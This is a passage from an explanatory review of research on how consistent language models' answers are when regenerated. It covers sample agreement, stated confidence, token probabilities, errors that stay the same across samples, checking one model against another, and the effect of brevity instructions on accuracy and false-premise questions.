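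A threshold of 0.6 also accepts sets in which one sample differs. Coverage then rises to 94.2% and accuracy falls to 84.2%. Subtracting the unanimous sets gives a rough check of calibration:

| Agreement among five samples | Prompt-model pairs | Accuracy of the majority answer |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 421 | 90.5% |
| Four | About 69 | About 45% |
| Three or fewer | About 30 | About 20% |

When 80% of the samples agreed, the majority answer was right only about 45% of the time. Agreement was useful for ranking answers but greatly overestimated their accuracy. The table mixes three kinds of task, including the format constraints, so these percentages should not be applied to factual questions. In OpenAI's SimpleQA test, by contrast, o1-preview's accuracy roughly equalled its agreement rate. A tester therefore has to measure how agreement relates to accuracy for each model and type of question.

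When the samples disagreed, Arana and colleagues also tried asking the model again, this time telling it to reason step by step, and used the new reply in place of the majority answer. This raised overall accuracy from 80.6% to 92.3%. Applying the same step to every prompt gave 100% accuracy but used 951,624 tokens. The targeted version used 737,865, which is 22.5% fewer.

The researchers acknowledge that part of the gain may come from the step-by-step instruction itself. The perfect score is also a reason for caution, because it means that GPT-4o-mini went from answering only 60% of the multiple-choice questions correctly to answering all of them correctly after the new instruction. Arana and colleagues suggest that easy tasks raised the average, but an average of 100% requires every answer to be right.

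The reduction in tokens may also depend on a comparison few people would face in practice. The targeted version made 421 fewer repairs and used 213,759 fewer tokens, or about 508 per repair. At that rate, asking for step-by-step reasoning once on all 520 items would have used about 264,000 tokens. Most of the reported token use seems to come from the five initial samples, which a system that always reasons does not need. The experiment supports using instability to find doubtful answers, but gives little reason to think this uses fewer tokens than reasoning from the start.

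### Whether right answers resemble each other

Methods that use agreement usually assume that right answers are more alike than wrong ones. Xiao and colleagues called this the consistency hypothesis and tested it in three forms. Under Sim-Correct, a right answer resembles the other right answers more than a wrong answer does. Under Sim-Separate, right answers resemble each other more than wrong answers resemble each other. Under Sim-Any, a right answer resembles all the other answers, right or wrong, more than a wrong answer does. Only Sim-Any can be used when nobody knows which answers are right.

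They tested the hypothesis on eight datasets covering question answering, summaries and database queries. All three forms of the hypothesis held on average on every dataset, and the difference was largest for Sim-Correct. Fine-tuning a model for database queries weakened the pattern on two of the three query datasets, possibly because the model's wrong replies became more alike.

An average over thousands of questions is a poor guide to any one of them, so the researchers divided each dataset into groups of questions and tested how often the difference was statistically significant within a group. For Natural Questions, each group needed at least five or six questions, with 30 replies per question, for Sim-Any to be significant in 60% of groups.

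When replies to different questions are pooled, right replies can be more alike than wrong ones even if there is no such difference within any single question. This happens, for example, if an easy question gets 30 similar right replies and a hard one gets 30 different wrong replies. The pattern still helps a tester rank questions by how doubtful they are, but it would not help a user choose between conflicting answers to the same question.

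Xiao and colleagues then used each reply's average similarity to the other replies as a measure of confidence. The table compares its AUROC with two methods that require token probabilities:

| Dataset and model | Similarity to other replies | Average token probability | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA, questions about a supplied text (Granite 13B) | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| TriviaQA, trivia without documents (Granite 13B) | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
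| Spider, database queries (Code Llama 34B) | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.54 |

Similarity did best each time, though its lead was smallest on trivia, the closest of the three to plain factual recall. Part of its advantage may come from mixing temperatures. The 30 replies were drawn at six temperatures between 0.25 and 1.5, and a reply drawn at 1.5 is more likely to be both wrong and unlike the others. A user who regenerates an answer at one fixed temperature would not get that benefit.

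### Stated confidence

Asking the model for a confidence score with its answer takes less compute than measuring agreement. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*. They tested three open reasoning models (gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1-8B) on 17 mostly multiple-choice tasks and asked for a confidence score out of 100 with every reply.

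Their combined score gives equal weight to the agreement rate and to the average confidence stated in the replies that gave the majority answer. If two samples agree and state 90% and 80%, for example, the combined score is half of 100% plus half of 85%, or 92.5%. The table shows the average AUROC in each subject area:

| Signal | Samples | Mathematics | Science and related subjects | Humanities and other subjects |
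|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Agreement | 2 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Combined | 2 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Stated confidence | 8 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Agreement | 8 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Combined | 8 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.77 |

Outside mathematics, a single stated confidence score predicted correctness better than agreement between two samples did. This is partly because two samples can only agree or disagree, which leaves many questions tied. Stated confidence can separate the tied questions, which helps explain why combining the two signals worked so well. In all three areas, the combined score with two samples did better than either signal alone with eight.

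The exact weights hardly mattered as long as both signals were used. When there were few samples, the two signals were less correlated and combining them helped most.

Del and colleagues conclude that agreement did not overtake stated confidence with up to eight samples. That is true of the averages, but with eight samples agreement was ahead on four of the 17 tasks. Its AUROC was 0.67 on law questions, compared with 0.59 for stated confidence, and 0.90 on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with 0.82. The AIME result is uncertain because it comes from only 60 problems. In physics and engineering, agreement led by less than 0.01.

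History is probably the task most similar to factual recall. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.64 from one sample and 0.68 from eight. Agreement among eight samples had an AUROC of 0.67, and the combined score reached 0.72. These results are modest. Some disagreement that would appear in free text may not show up in multiple-choice answers.

Agreement may predict correctness less well when a model reasons at length. Del and colleagues compared gpt-oss-20b at high and low reasoning effort with the same total number of tokens. Agreement was a much weaker signal at high effort, while stated confidence remained a strong one. This may be because a model with room to reason can consider and reject several answers within one reply, so less of its uncertainty appears as differences between replies.

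How well stated confidence predicts correctness depends partly on how it is obtained. On mathematics, six methods gave AUROCs from 0.68 to 0.74 with the same models. Some methods asked for confidence with the answer, while others had the model reread its reasoning and judge it, but rereading did not consistently help. Del and colleagues did not measure calibration, because models often state confidence on a distorted scale and agreement among a few samples can take only a few values.

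### Token probabilities

Token probabilities, where a provider reveals them, are available from a single reply. In the older comparisons above, they mostly predicted correctness less well than agreement did, partly because they include uncertainty about wording. They can also be uninformative when a reply contains a lot of reasoning. When Wang and colleagues weighted each vote by the reply's average token probability, accuracy on GSM8K was 74.1%, almost the same as the 74.4% from a simple count, because PaLM assigned similar probabilities to all its solutions, right or wrong.

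A more recent approach for reasoning models uses the probabilities of the tokens that state the confidence. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a version that averages over all ten possible first digits after "0.", weighted by their probabilities. Each digit stands for the middle of its range, so 8 stands for 0.85. If the model gives 8 a probability of 0.6 and 9 a probability of 0.4, its confidence is 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.89. This average distinguishes between two replies that both state 0.8 but for which the model gave different probabilities to the other digits.

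This method had an AUROC of 0.836 before a form of calibration training and 0.877 afterwards, on questions similar to those used in training. The same paper reports a "self-consistency" score, but it averages the confidence stated in the replies that gave the majority answer, so it does not measure how many replies agreed. These results therefore do not show whether token probabilities predict correctness better than agreement does for reasoning models.

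*Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) describes three more comparisons with conflicting results. Tian and colleagues (2023) found stated confidence better calibrated than probabilities estimated by sampling, while Xiong and colleagues (2024) found agreement better than stated confidence. Ni and colleagues (2024) found token probabilities better than stated confidence for less common questions. The 2026 paper reports that the choice of measurement can change which signal looks better, even when the answers are identical. A tester choosing a signal should therefore compare signals on the same answers and check ranking and calibration separately.

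### The cost of more samples

Measuring agreement takes more computation than the alternatives because every sample is a full reply, so generating ten samples takes about ten times as much as generating one. Stated confidence adds only a few tokens to one reply, and token probabilities add none. Free-text answers also need grouping. If all ten answers differ, the procedure of Kuhn and colleagues has to compare 45 pairs. SelfCheckGPT takes even more computation, because its best version needs about 160 judgements for a typical passage of eight sentences and 20 samples.

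Drawing ten samples may still take little compute when the answer is one word, but a reasoning model can write thousands of tokens before it answers. Del and colleagues allowed up to 60,000 per sample. They recommend drawing two samples and combining agreement with stated confidence. In their science tasks, this combination had an AUROC of 0.80, compared with 0.74 for a single stated confidence score, and used about twice the compute. Six more samples raised the AUROC only to 0.82.

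## Wrong answers that stay the same

When Arana and colleagues drew five samples per prompt, 40 of the 421 unanimous answers were wrong. More samples would expose some of these errors, but not the ones a model repeats almost every time. If GPT-4o had given the outdated height of Mount Bartle Frere in all 500 replies, its disagreement rate would have been zero even though every answer was wrong.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call this a self-consistent error. Their formal definition compares the model's greedy answer with k random samples for the same prompt. A wrong greedy answer is a self-consistent error if every sample has the same meaning as it, and an inconsistent, or unstable, error if at least one sample differs in meaning.

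The researchers drew 15 samples at temperature 0.5 for each wrong greedy answer and compared all 16 replies in pairs, using the mutual entailment method of Kuhn and colleagues. If the method wrongly separated replies with the same meaning even once, the error moved into the unstable group, so some self-consistent errors may have been missed. Llama 3.1 70B judged whether answers were right and disagreed with a human on one of the 300 answers the researchers checked. The researchers excluded refusals.

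### How these errors change with model size

Tan, Sun and colleagues tested five Qwen2.5 chat models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and four Llama 3 chat models with 1 to 70 billion. The questions came from TriviaQA and SciQ, a science question set. Larger models made far fewer unstable errors, but the number of self-consistent errors held steady or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors therefore made up a growing share of all errors.

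The number of self-consistent errors can stay steady while the errors themselves change. A larger model may correct some of a smaller model's self-consistent errors but give the same wrong answer each time to other questions where the smaller model's answers varied. All nine models date from 2024, so the trend may not continue in today's much larger systems.

An invented example shows how this affects a tester who relies on instability. Two models answer the same 100 questions several times each:

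| Modal answer | Model one | Model two |
|---|---|---|
| Right and unanimous | 60 | 85 |
| Right but not unanimous | 10 | 5 |
| Wrong and unanimous | 9 | 7 |
| Wrong but not unanimous | 21 | 3 |

Unanimous answers are right 87% of the time for model one (60 of 69) and 92% for model two (85 of 92). But instability detects 21 of model one's 30 errors and only 3 of model two's 10. With unanimity as the only signal, the AUROC is 0.78 for model one and 0.62 for model two.

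Model two is the better choice because it makes fewer errors of both kinds. But its unstable answers are less useful as a warning, since five of the eight are right. A tester who checked only those eight would find three errors and miss seven.

### How well existing methods detect them

To compare detection methods, Tan, Sun and colleagues built two test sets for each model and question source. Both had the same number of errors, but in one they were all self-consistent and in the other all unstable. The table gives the range of AUROCs across four models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and 14B, and a Mistral model with 12 billion parameters) and both question sources:

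| Method | Unstable errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.36 to 0.54 |
| Average token probability | 0.65 to 0.86 | 0.46 to 0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67 to 0.85 | 0.53 to 0.75 |
| Probe trained on the other question source | 0.86 to 0.92 | 0.69 to 0.79 |
| Probe trained on the same question source | 0.86 to 0.96 | 0.75 to 0.86 |

Semantic entropy scored low largely because it measures variation, and the researchers selected only errors that did not vary across 15 samples. Some right answers did vary, so they received higher uncertainty scores than the errors, which explains how the AUROC could fall below 0.5.

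The results for the other methods are more informative because those methods do not measure differences between samples. Token probabilities were often little better than chance. P(True), which here means asking the model whether its one proposed answer is true, did somewhat better. A probe, a small classifier applied to the model's internal activity, did best. Even so, probes were worse at detecting self-consistent errors than unstable ones in every comparison.

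Training a probe requires questions with known answers and access to the model's internal activity, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not give to ordinary users. Probes trained on the other question source scored lower, which suggests that the training questions need to be similar to those the model will face.

### Confident errors despite correct knowledge

A model may give a wrong answer with high confidence even though it reliably gives the right one when the prompt is slightly different. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) looked for such errors in three base models (Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B) and their chat versions.

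They first tested each base model's knowledge with questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Each prompt contained three example questions with answers, and they collected one greedy answer and five samples at temperature 0.5. They counted the model as having the knowledge if all six answers were right and as lacking it if none was. On TriviaQA, the models got all six right on about two-thirds of the questions and none right on about 30%.

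The researchers then asked the questions again with a different introduction, such as an instruction to be truthful. The base models gave wrong answers to between 4% and 14% of the questions they had answered correctly six times. For example, Llama 3.1 8B had named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but changed its answer to the Arctic fox after an instruction to be "truthful and meticulously accurate".

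Simhi and colleagues identified confident errors with three measures: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap in probability between the top two tokens, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Of the errors models made despite knowing the right answer, between 9% and 43% counted as confident, depending on the model, question set and measure. Not all of these would be self-consistent errors, since an answer could pass the threshold without being the same in every sample.

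Regenerating the answer would often miss such errors because it repeats the prompt that caused them. Rewording the question may work better. Simhi and colleagues used semantic entropy to identify confident errors on Natural Questions under two kinds of prompt, and only 13% to 27% of the combined set appeared under both. Random sets of errors of the same size overlapped by 4% to 10%, so the confident errors were not just noise, but most still depended on the prompt.

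The researchers also tested whether the models had the knowledge missing from their wrong answers. They shifted each model's internal activity in a direction that separated its right answers from its wrong ones. On TriviaQA, this corrected 13% to 21% of the errors made despite knowledge, compared with 5% to 7% of errors on questions where the model had never given the right answer. The difference supports separating the two kinds of error, although most errors of both kinds remained.

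Simhi and colleagues acknowledge that they provoked the errors by changing the prompts, so errors in ordinary use may have other causes. Their figures show that a model can have correct knowledge and still be confidently wrong, but they don't measure how often this happens to users.

### Possible causes

Tan, Sun and colleagues do not establish the cause but suggest misconceptions in the training data or biases from supervised training. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* offers some support for the role of misconceptions. In that 2026 benchmark, when models answered a multiple-choice question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. However, a badly worded question or a tempting option could produce the same pattern without any misconception in the training text.

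Other evidence suggests that shared misconceptions explain only some self-consistent errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently repeated only 9.6% of the self-consistent errors that Qwen2.5-14B made. If misconceptions common on the web were the main cause, the two models would probably share more of these errors, since both learned from large amounts of web text. The comparison is not conclusive, because the larger Llama model may have learned the right answers to some of those questions.

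Post-training often makes chat models overconfident, and it could also turn errors that vary across regenerations into errors that stay the same. Simhi and colleagues found that about 20% of the base Mistral model's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the chat version's errors had one of at least 0.9. This is fairly direct evidence because the two versions share the same pretraining.

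A low sampling temperature can also hide variation in wrong answers. Suppose a model has two possible single-token answers at temperature 1, a wrong one with a probability of 90% and the right one with 10%. All of 15 samples would be wrong 21% of the time at temperature 1, but 83% of the time at temperature 0.5. Some of the errors that Tan, Sun and colleagues counted as self-consistent would therefore vary at a higher temperature.

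Temperature cannot fully explain why wrong answers stay the same. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed answers that 53 participants in a graduate course had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, drawing 50 samples per question at temperature 1. In 77% of the tests on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed. The majority answer was wrong in 48% of those tests.

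GPT-4.1 was also more consistent than the smaller GPT-4.1 mini (89% average agreement compared with 82%) but slightly less accurate (48% compared with 52%). Ding notes that this fits the known effects of post-training but does not identify the cause. Participants wrote their own prompts, and on 28% of the questions GPT-4.1 gave a confident wrong answer to every participant who tried the question. Many of these errors therefore persisted when the wording changed, unlike most of those in *HACK*, though some questions may have had faulty answer keys.

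The order of the options was another cause. Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, and GPT-4.1's majority choice had the same content in every order for only 56% of the questions. Some of the agreement came from a bias toward certain letters, which would not affect free-text answers.

Reasoning before answering may make errors more alike too. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran two Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off, drawing eight samples per problem from five sets of mathematics and multiple-choice questions. Because the model's weights stayed the same, differences in training could not explain the results. The measure was the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem matched:

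collision rate = Σₐ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

Here n is the number of wrong samples for a problem, and nₐ is the number that give the wrong answer a. If four of six wrong samples give the same answer, and the other two differ from it and from each other, the rate is (4 × 3) / (6 × 5), or 40%.

Reasoning raised the average rate in all ten comparisons. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the rate rose from 38% to 51% on a set of mathematics problems and from 65% to 77% on GPQA Diamond. Reasoning also made the models more accurate, so the two modes failed on different problems. When Althoubi compared only problems on which both modes produced at least two wrong samples, the rate was still higher with reasoning in all nine comparisons that had enough data.

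Reasoning still helped overall. The share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 37% to 14%. As in the invented example, the model made fewer errors, but the remaining ones were harder to detect from disagreement among samples. The study did not test free-text factual recall.

### Asking a second model

The small overlap between Qwen2.5-14B and Llama 3.1 70B suggests that asking another model and comparing the answers could be a simple remedy. Simhi and colleagues also found little overlap between models. When two models both had the knowledge to answer, only 9% to 16% of their combined set of errors appeared in both.

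Comparing answers between models also produces false alarms. In the invented example, suppose another model repeats 10% of model two's seven unanimous errors and is wrong on 10% of the 85 questions that model two answers correctly and unanimously. The comparison would flag about six of the errors, but also eight or nine right answers. It would not show which answer in each conflicting pair was right.

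Tan, Sun and colleagues developed a method that does not need a second answer. They give the first model's answer to another model, called the verifier, and train a probe on the verifier's internal activity. They then combine its score with that of a probe on the first model:

combined score = (1 − λ) × first model's score + λ × verifier's score

The researchers chose the weight λ, between 0 and 1, that worked best on a separate set of questions. The table shows how well the method detected Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent errors on SciQ. The probe on Qwen2.5-7B alone had an AUROC of 0.825.

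| Verifier | λ | AUROC, verifier alone | AUROC, combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.25 | 0.813 | 0.836 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.50 | 0.813 | 0.845 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.85 | 0.874 | 0.879 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.00 | 0.869 | 0.869 |

Tan, Sun and colleagues recommend a larger verifier from a different family. With the two large verifiers, most or all of the weight went to the verifier, so much of the gain may come from the larger model knowing more. Someone who can run a 70-billion-parameter model could also ask it the question directly. The small verifiers are a better test of whether a different perspective helps, and they improved the AUROC by only 0.01 to 0.02.

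In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on HELM, a benchmark collection from Stanford. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

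These results can be consistent with an overlap of only 9.6%, because Kim, Garg and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong. Suppose Llama is wrong on 30% of the questions where Qwen makes a self-consistent error, gives Qwen's answer on 60% of those, and repeats that answer in every sample on half of the remaining questions. The overlap is then 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 9%. A second model is useful here mainly because it often answers correctly, not because its errors are unrelated to the first model's.

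*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports how much a second model adds on numerical estimation questions. Across 15 small models, the errors of two answers had a correlation of 0.91 if they came from the same model and 0.59 if they came from different models. For n answers whose errors have a correlation of r, a standard formula gives the equivalent number of independent answers:

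effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

Two answers from the same model count as about 1.05 independent answers, and two from different models count as about 1.26. Even 30 answers from different models would count as only 1.65. A second model therefore helps more than a second sample, but the benefit of adding more models soon levels off.

Taking a majority vote can be less accurate than using the best model alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but this is no better than chance, since 15 random guesses among four options would include the right answer about 98.7% of the time.

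### Whether different models' errors have become more alike

If errors become more alike as models improve, checking one model against another will catch fewer of them. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that pairs of more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even after accounting for whether the same company made them. They compared stronger models with weaker ones using data that ends in 2025, so they did not directly measure change over time.

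Ding also tested later models, comparing GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 GPQA questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them, about twice as many as expected by chance. GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 chose the same wrong option on 6 of the 12 questions they both missed, which was not statistically significant. The samples are small, and Ding could not control the temperature of the Claude models.

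*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) reports a broader test of how often two models give the same wrong answer, using 38 models and ten benchmarks with five samples per question. The measure corrects for each model's error rate and for how strongly a question's wrong answers attracted the other models. A score of 0 means no more matching errors than chance, and 1 is the maximum. Pairs of models whose writing had the most similar structure averaged 0.17, compared with 0.09 for the least similar pairs.

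The models therefore shared more errors than chance would produce, but choosing a checker that writes differently may reduce the overlap. The correction hides some shared errors because it counts a misconception common to nearly all the models as part of the chance level. Tieman and Markou did not test whether the scores had risen over time.

Other 2026 studies compare older and newer models but do not measure factual errors. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) reports an agreement score of 0.056 for pairs of 2024 models and 0.178 for pairs of 2026 models. The newer group contained more large commercial models, so the effects of size and release date are hard to separate. In *The One-Word Census* (2026), newer models chose more conventional one-word answers, but the trend was no longer statistically significant when small and large models were compared separately.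 On one text-measurement task in *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), the correlation between OpenAI and Google models rose only from 0.91 to 0.92 after an upgrade.

The evidence that stronger models share errors is therefore better than the evidence that newer models share more of them. Researchers could test the second claim directly by asking older and newer models with similar accuracy the same new factual questions, but no such test seems to exist yet.

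### Looking up the answer

Retrieval gives a model documents from a search before it answers, which can supply a fact that the model did not learn in training. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) distinguishes errors that change with the prompt from those that persist, and suggests checking the persistent ones against external sources. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* also recommends grounding answers in sources instead of relying on agreement between models.

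Neither work tests whether retrieval corrects self-consistent errors. The best indirect evidence comes from *SelfCheckGPT*, in which comparing passages with Wikipedia ranked them by accuracy better than comparing them with the model's own samples. The benefit depends on the source, since a search that returned the outdated height of Mount Bartle Frere could lead a model to replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

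Some systems could save time by searching only when their answers vary. In the invented example, model two would need eight searches, which could correct at most three of its ten errors. To correct the other seven, the system would also have to check some unanimous answers, for instance whenever the question concerns an obscure fact or a mistake could do serious harm.

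## What brevity instructions do to answers and their stability

A brevity instruction is a line in the prompt that limits the answer's length, such as "be concise" or "answer in one word". Users add one to save reading time, and developers do so because shorter replies cost less and arrive sooner. The instruction can affect stability in three ways. A short reply has less text that can differ between samples, it may leave out reasoning that would have come before the answer, and it has little room to explain that the question rests on a false assumption.

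The experiments on brevity described below measured accuracy, not how often regenerated answers change. Their implications for stability are therefore inferences.

### Less text in which to differ

If a question has a single short answer, removing the words around the answer should not by itself change the disagreement rate, because the rate does not depend on wording. The measured rate may still fall a little, since short answers are easier to extract and group correctly.

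Replies that make several claims are different. Suppose each claim has a 5% chance of differing between two replies, independently of the others. The chance that the replies differ somewhere grows quickly with their length:

| Claims in each reply | Chance that two replies differ on at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |

An instruction to be brief can make answers more stable without reducing the model's uncertainty about any fact, because a shorter answer contains fewer claims that could change. If each claim had an independent 5% chance of changing when the answer was regenerated, an answer with ten claims would have about a 40% chance of at least one change. Cutting the answer to one claim would lower that chance to 5%.

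Testers therefore have to split long replies into claims and check whether the other replies support, contradict or omit each one. LUQ, a 2024 method designed for long texts, works much like SelfCheckGPT and scores each sentence by how well the other replies support it.

Measuring disagreement between replies requires a rule for omitted details. In an invented example, ten replies about a mountain all give its height, and five of them also give the year of the first ascent. Three of those five give the same year, and the other two differ from them and from each other. Of the ten pairs of replies that both include a year, seven conflict, so the disagreement rate for the year is 70%. If the tester compared all 45 pairs and counted an omission as agreement, the rate would be only 16%.

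Under the instruction "answer in one sentence", most replies would probably give only the height, so the measurement would miss the model's uncertainty about the year. A fair test of brevity compares only the claims that appear under both prompts, or uses a separate question for each fact.

### Less reasoning before the answer

Many chat models explain their way to an answer unless the prompt tells them not to. Removing that reasoning can make the final answer either more or less stable. Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and a model that answers directly gives A with probability 0.6. The table compares this with two ways in which reasoning could change the probabilities:

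| How the model answers | Probability of A | Disagreement rate | Accuracy if A is right | Accuracy if B is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directly | 0.6 | 0.48 | 60% | 40% |
| After reasoning that usually leads to A | 0.9 | 0.18 | 90% | 10% |
| After reasoning that splits evenly | 0.5 | 0.50 | 50% | 50% |

If reasoning usually leads to A, a brevity instruction that removes the reasoning raises the disagreement rate from 0.18 to 0.48. If reasoning splits evenly between A and B, removing it lowers the rate slightly, from 0.50 to 0.48. In the first case, if B is right, the instruction raises accuracy from 10% to 40% even though it makes the answers much less stable.

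Reasoning is more likely to lead to the same answer each time when the question requires working something out, as in arithmetic. It may lead to different answers when the arguments are balanced, as in the legal questions on which models gave contradictory but sound analyses. The closest direct evidence is Suzuki's test on medical device documents, where labels changed more often in most deployments when reasoning was at its lowest setting. However, that test changed the reasoning setting rather than the wording of the prompt.

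Some recent models reason before they write the visible reply. With these models, "Answer in one word" may shorten only the reply and leave the earlier reasoning in place. Anyone testing brevity on such a model should record how many reasoning tokens it used, to check whether the instruction reduced the reasoning too.

Direct answers also need not be badly calibrated, as Nakkiran and colleagues' tests on base models showed.

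### When brevity improves accuracy

Long replies give a model more chances to make a mistake, so a length limit can help. Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, ran 31 models on 1,485 problems from five benchmarks. On 115 of the problems (7.7%), small models were right more often than large ones. Hakim suspected that the large models were writing too much and tested seven models on these problems with three kinds of prompt: one with no length limit, a "brief" one that allowed under 50 words for mathematics and 10 for reading comprehension, and one that asked for only the final answer.

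The brief prompt raised the accuracy of the large models from 40.2% to 66.5% and lowered that of the small models from 84.4% to 81.3%. The effect varied by benchmark:

| Benchmark | Problems selected | Small models' lead with no limit | Small models' lead with the brief prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 28 | 71.4 points | 18.8 points |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 29 | 56.0 points | 21.6 points |
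| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) | 34 | 23.5 points | 24.3 points |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 13 | 13.1 points | −7.7 points |
| MMLU-STEM (science and mathematics) | 11 | 27.3 points | −15.9 points |

A negative figure means the large models were ahead. The two reversals are based on only 13 and 11 problems. On BoolQ the gap did not shrink, which Hakim attributes to the need to combine information from different parts of the passage.

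The 26-point gain applies only to problems chosen because large models did badly on them. Spread over all 1,485 problems, it would add about two percentage points. A loss of 2.2 points on the other 1,370 problems, which the experiment with brief prompts did not include, would cancel it.

The selection also makes some improvement likely with any added instruction, because the large models had failed many of these problems with one fixed prompt and any new wording gives them another chance. The experiment did not test an instruction of similar length unrelated to brevity, which would have shown how much of the gain came from the new wording alone. Two of the four "large" models also had only 32 and 67 billion parameters, below Hakim's own threshold of 70 billion for a large model.

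Asking for the answer alone narrowed the gap to 7.8 points, but accuracy declined in both groups. Hakim concludes that some reasoning is useful. The large models' median reply was 197 tokens with no limit, 78 with the brief prompt and 57 when the prompt asked for the answer alone, so many replies to that last prompt evidently contained more than an answer.

Hakim used greedy decoding, so the results show how the models' leading replies changed but not how often regenerated answers would differ. For example, if an instruction raised the probability of the right answer from 0.45 to 0.55, the greedy answer could change from wrong to right. If there were only one wrong alternative, the chance that two sampled answers disagree would be 0.495 both before and after the instruction.

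### Less room to reject a false premise

The best-known evidence that brevity does harm comes from Giskard, a French company that sells AI testing. Its benchmark, described in *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025), includes 876 questions in English, French and Spanish based on satirical or misleading articles and forum posts. One asks which country plans to send elite units to protect French institutions if the Rassemblement National party wins the elections. No country had such a plan, but one model named Italy and described a confidential agreement between the Italian and French governments.

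The researchers tested 17 non-reasoning models with four neutral prompts, such as one that told the model to answer the user's questions, and four similar prompts that added a request to answer concisely, briefly or in a few words. Each model received about 430 questions with a neutral prompt and 446 with a concise one.

GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the replies by majority vote. If the question contained an invented event, a reply passed if it denied the event, claimed no knowledge of it or made clear that the question was a joke. If the question was reasonable and only the original answer was satirical, a reply passed unless it repeated that answer as fact, so other wrong answers also passed. The pass rate therefore measures resistance to particular false stories, not general accuracy.

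Concise prompts significantly lowered the pass rate for 11 of the 17 models. According to press coverage, the rate fell from 84% to 64% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and from 74% to 63% for GPT-4o. With samples of this size, each drop has a margin of error of about six percentage points. The effect was not significant for the other six models, including GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B.

Giskard has a commercial interest in showing that small prompt changes need testing, and its blog post on the results ends with an invitation to book a demonstration. But the company published a set of the questions and its code, so anyone can check the work. A more important limitation is that the significance tests covered only the satirical questions. The drop of up to 20 points should not be applied to the benchmark's 679 questions drawn from Wikipedia and news articles.

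Dora (2025), in *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers*, gives Giskard's explanation that a convincing rebuttal usually needs more words than a false answer. Length cannot be the whole reason, because the judges would have accepted a reply as short as "No dog has ever been president". The instruction may also make the model more likely to supply what the question asks for, such as a name. Testing a prompt that asked for a short answer but explicitly allowed a short correction would help separate the two explanations.

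Giskard's *Phare LLM benchmark V2* compares GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet with earlier models from the same companies and reports that newer models do not consistently do better on hallucination. This result does not compare brief prompts with neutral ones.

The drop in Gemini's pass rate from 84% to 64% could accompany very different changes in stability. If every question had the same 84% chance of a pass, two regenerations would differ in whether they passed 27% of the time, and at 64% they would differ 46% of the time. But if the model always passed on 84% of the questions and always failed on the rest, regenerations would never differ in this way, and that could still be true at 64%. Brevity would then have turned stable, correct replies into stable errors. Regenerating each answer under both prompts would show which happened.

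### One-word answers that are stable and wrong

A one-word answer can stay the same when regenerated and still be wrong. In a user's informal tests in 2025, ChatGPT often answered "yes" when asked for a one-word answer to whether any mammoths were still alive in December, which most people would take to mean last December. It correctly answered "no" for other extinct animals, including Steller's sea cows and steppe bison.

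The user suspected that news stories were responsible. Mammoths survived on Wrangel Island, in the Arctic Ocean, thousands of years longer than scientists once believed, and many articles reported the discovery. When the user asked about mainland mammoths instead, the answer changed to "no".

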